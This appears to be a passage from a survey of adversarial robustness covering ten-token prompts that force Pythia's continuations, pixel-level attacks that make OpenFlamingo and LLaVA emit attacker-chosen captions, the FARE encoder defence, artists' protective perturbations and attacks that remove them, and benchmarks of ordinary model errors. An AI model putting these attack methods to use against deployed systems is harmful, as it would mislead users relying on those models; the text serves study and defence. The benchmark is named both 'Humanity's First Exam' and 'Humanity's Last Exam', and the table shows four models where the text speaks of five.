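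Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested this in more detail in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They searched for ten-token prompts that made the model Pythia continue with one exact phrase, then deleted tokens one by one. The search had to fill all ten places, even when fewer tokens would have been enough. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts without changing the continuation, and about a fifth of all tokens turned out to be useless.

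Next they tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three quarters of the remaining tokens had at least one replacement that left the continuation unchanged. Some were fillers, which could be replaced with almost anything but not deleted. Others were keywords, which had only a few possible replacements, usually with related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". This explains much of the earlier result, because an "unknown" token is only one possible replacement and may be a bad one.

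The last token was the one the researchers could hardly ever delete or replace. It usually led naturally into the continuation, as "they" leads into "attack the body's own tissues". Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occurred in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first was about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

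Some of the same deletions and replacements had similar effects on ordinary prompts. The models seem to process normal sentences, too, partly as a collection of keywords, with the last word having a strong influence. Nguyen and colleagues had found something similar in 2014 in an image classifier, which added up the red stitches in a picture and labeled it a baseball.

### Pictures that a language model misreads

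Many chat models that accept pictures join a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into embeddings. The open models OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use the image encoder from CLIP, which learned to give pictures and their captions similar embeddings. An attacker can follow the gradient back through the language model and the encoder to the pixels, then change them by tiny amounts, which avoids the problem of discrete words.

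*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023) showed that changing an image's pixels by at most one brightness level out of 255 could make OpenFlamingo produce exactly the caption an attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues had made Show-and-Tell produce chosen captions in 2017, so the weakness had persisted through six years of progress in image captioning.

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that developers usually train the image encoder beforehand, on pictures alone or with captions, and that its weaknesses then pass to the combined model. Of the 65 peer-reviewed studies they tabulate, 58 attacked through images or video and only 9 through sound, so much less is known about sound. Newer captioning models can also fail after large changes to a small area of a picture. *CaptionFool* (2026) reports a single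 pattern that fools them 94% to 96% of the time and covers 7 of the 577 patches into which such a model divides a picture.

If the encoder is the weak part, a defender can try to replace it alone. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced a method called FARE, which retrains the encoder to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \big\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

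Here $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi_\theta$ the new one. The formula is that of Mądry and colleagues, with embeddings in place of classes. The attacker looks for the change that moves the embedding furthest, and training pulls the embedding back to where the original encoder put the clean picture. An earlier method, TeCoA, used the names of the ImageNet classes in training, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that it overfitted to those classes. FARE needs no labels. Because its embeddings stay close to the old ones, the language model can use the new encoder without being retrained.

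*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested the FARE encoder with targeted attacks. The attacks succeeded nearly every time against LLaVA with its original encoder. The FARE encoder partly resisted small changes, but the attacks largely succeeded again with changes of 8 brightness levels, twice the size it had been trained on. The paper's own encoders suppressed the attacks and still gave good captions.

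### Perturbations that protect pictures

In 2023, researchers introduced two tools that protect pictures from image generators by adding adversarial perturbations. Diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, had made it easy to edit someone's photograph or copy an artist's style. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) presented PhotoGuard, which "immunizes" a photograph against such editing. The owner adds an invisible perturbation to the photograph before publishing it, so that later edits by a diffusion model look unrealistic.

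*Glaze* (2023) describes a tool meant to stop people from fine-tuning an image generator on an artist's work to copy its style. The tool adds a perturbation, called a "cloak", that makes each work look to the generator as if it were in a different style, so the generator learns the wrong one. PhotoGuard's perturbation is an ordinary adversarial example, but Glaze's takes effect during training, which makes it closer to poisoning.

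Both tools reverse the usual positions, because the defender is now the one who perturbs the picture. The owner has to choose a perturbation once and publish it, and anyone who wants to copy the picture can then try any method, including ones invented later. Tramèr and colleagues had beaten thirteen defences by designing attacks for each. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues greatly weakened the protection with much less effort, using ready-made techniques such as upscaling, in which a program enlarges a picture and fills in the detail. From a study in which people judged the imitations, they concluded that anyone could easily get past all the existing tools, and they warned that such tools give artists a false sense of security.

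The developers of Glaze responded in a note. They had first tried the upscaling attack with their own version, then added tests with the original code after Hönig and colleagues shared it. They conceded that the original code produced better pictures than theirs, but found that the damage to the protection varied considerably between styles and artists, and said no single test could capture it. They also used what they had learned to make version 2.1 of Glaze more resistant.

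The reply's point about variation is fair, and an artist whose style resists the attack may still benefit. But the reply doesn't answer the main objection, because a new version can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reported further weaknesses in Glaze and a related tool, NightShade. By then, people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times.

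According to *MIRAGE* (2026), PhotoGuard and similar methods need the editing model's weights and the instruction that the person editing the image will type, and the owner of a photograph has neither. None of the existing methods tested in the paper worked on closed commercial systems. *MIRAGE* proposes exploiting the moderation in these systems so that they wrongly treat the protected picture as forbidden.

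### Worst cases and ordinary mistakes

All of these attacks look for inputs on which a model fails. Models also fail when nobody is attacking them, and the two kinds of failure need separate tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the second kind in 18 recent models, using 544 questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants.

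Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times, and from the results calculated how often a model would succeed under different rules.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | Right four times on all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
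| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% under the strictest rule, which requires sixteen correct answers. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. A model that always got the same 97% of questions right and the rest wrong would pass 89% of families, because repeating a family's four questions would not change the result. The best models are much closer to the second case. GPT-6.2 Astra, in particular, hardly ever changes between right and wrong on the same question, and it consistently misses a few.

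Different models often share these failures. In one set of four variants of a question about spatial positions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers. This resembles the transfer of adversarial examples between models, though no one had optimised the question.

However, Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong, so the questions were not a random sample. This selection amounts to a very weak search. They also kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had answered its original correctly. People were right on 90.8% of those originals, and all four were right on 86 of the 136, so people would also look unreliable under a rule that allowed no errors.

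Tests that add a deliberate distraction fall between these two kinds. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems with and without a red herring, an irrelevant detail that might mislead them. When the models did not have to explain their answers, the red herring lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%. But the models were about as consistent with the red herring (0.867) as without it (0.860), on a scale where 1 means the same answer every time, so repeating a question would not have exposed these errors.

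A search for the worst case is a harsher test than a benchmark, because it continues until the model fails or the attacker runs out of attempts. A high score on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore no evidence that a model would withstand such a search. Text and image attacks in this period succeeded on nearly every input against models that were accurate on ordinary inputs.

More reasoning before an answer makes models more reliable on simple questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's score under the strictest rule rose from 63.1% with little reasoning to 80.5% with a lot. Nearly all of the gain came from text and symbols. The score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about what a picture shows. If more reasoning doesn't correct a model's ordinary misreadings of pictures, it may not help much more when an attacker deliberately causes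 errors in the image encoder.
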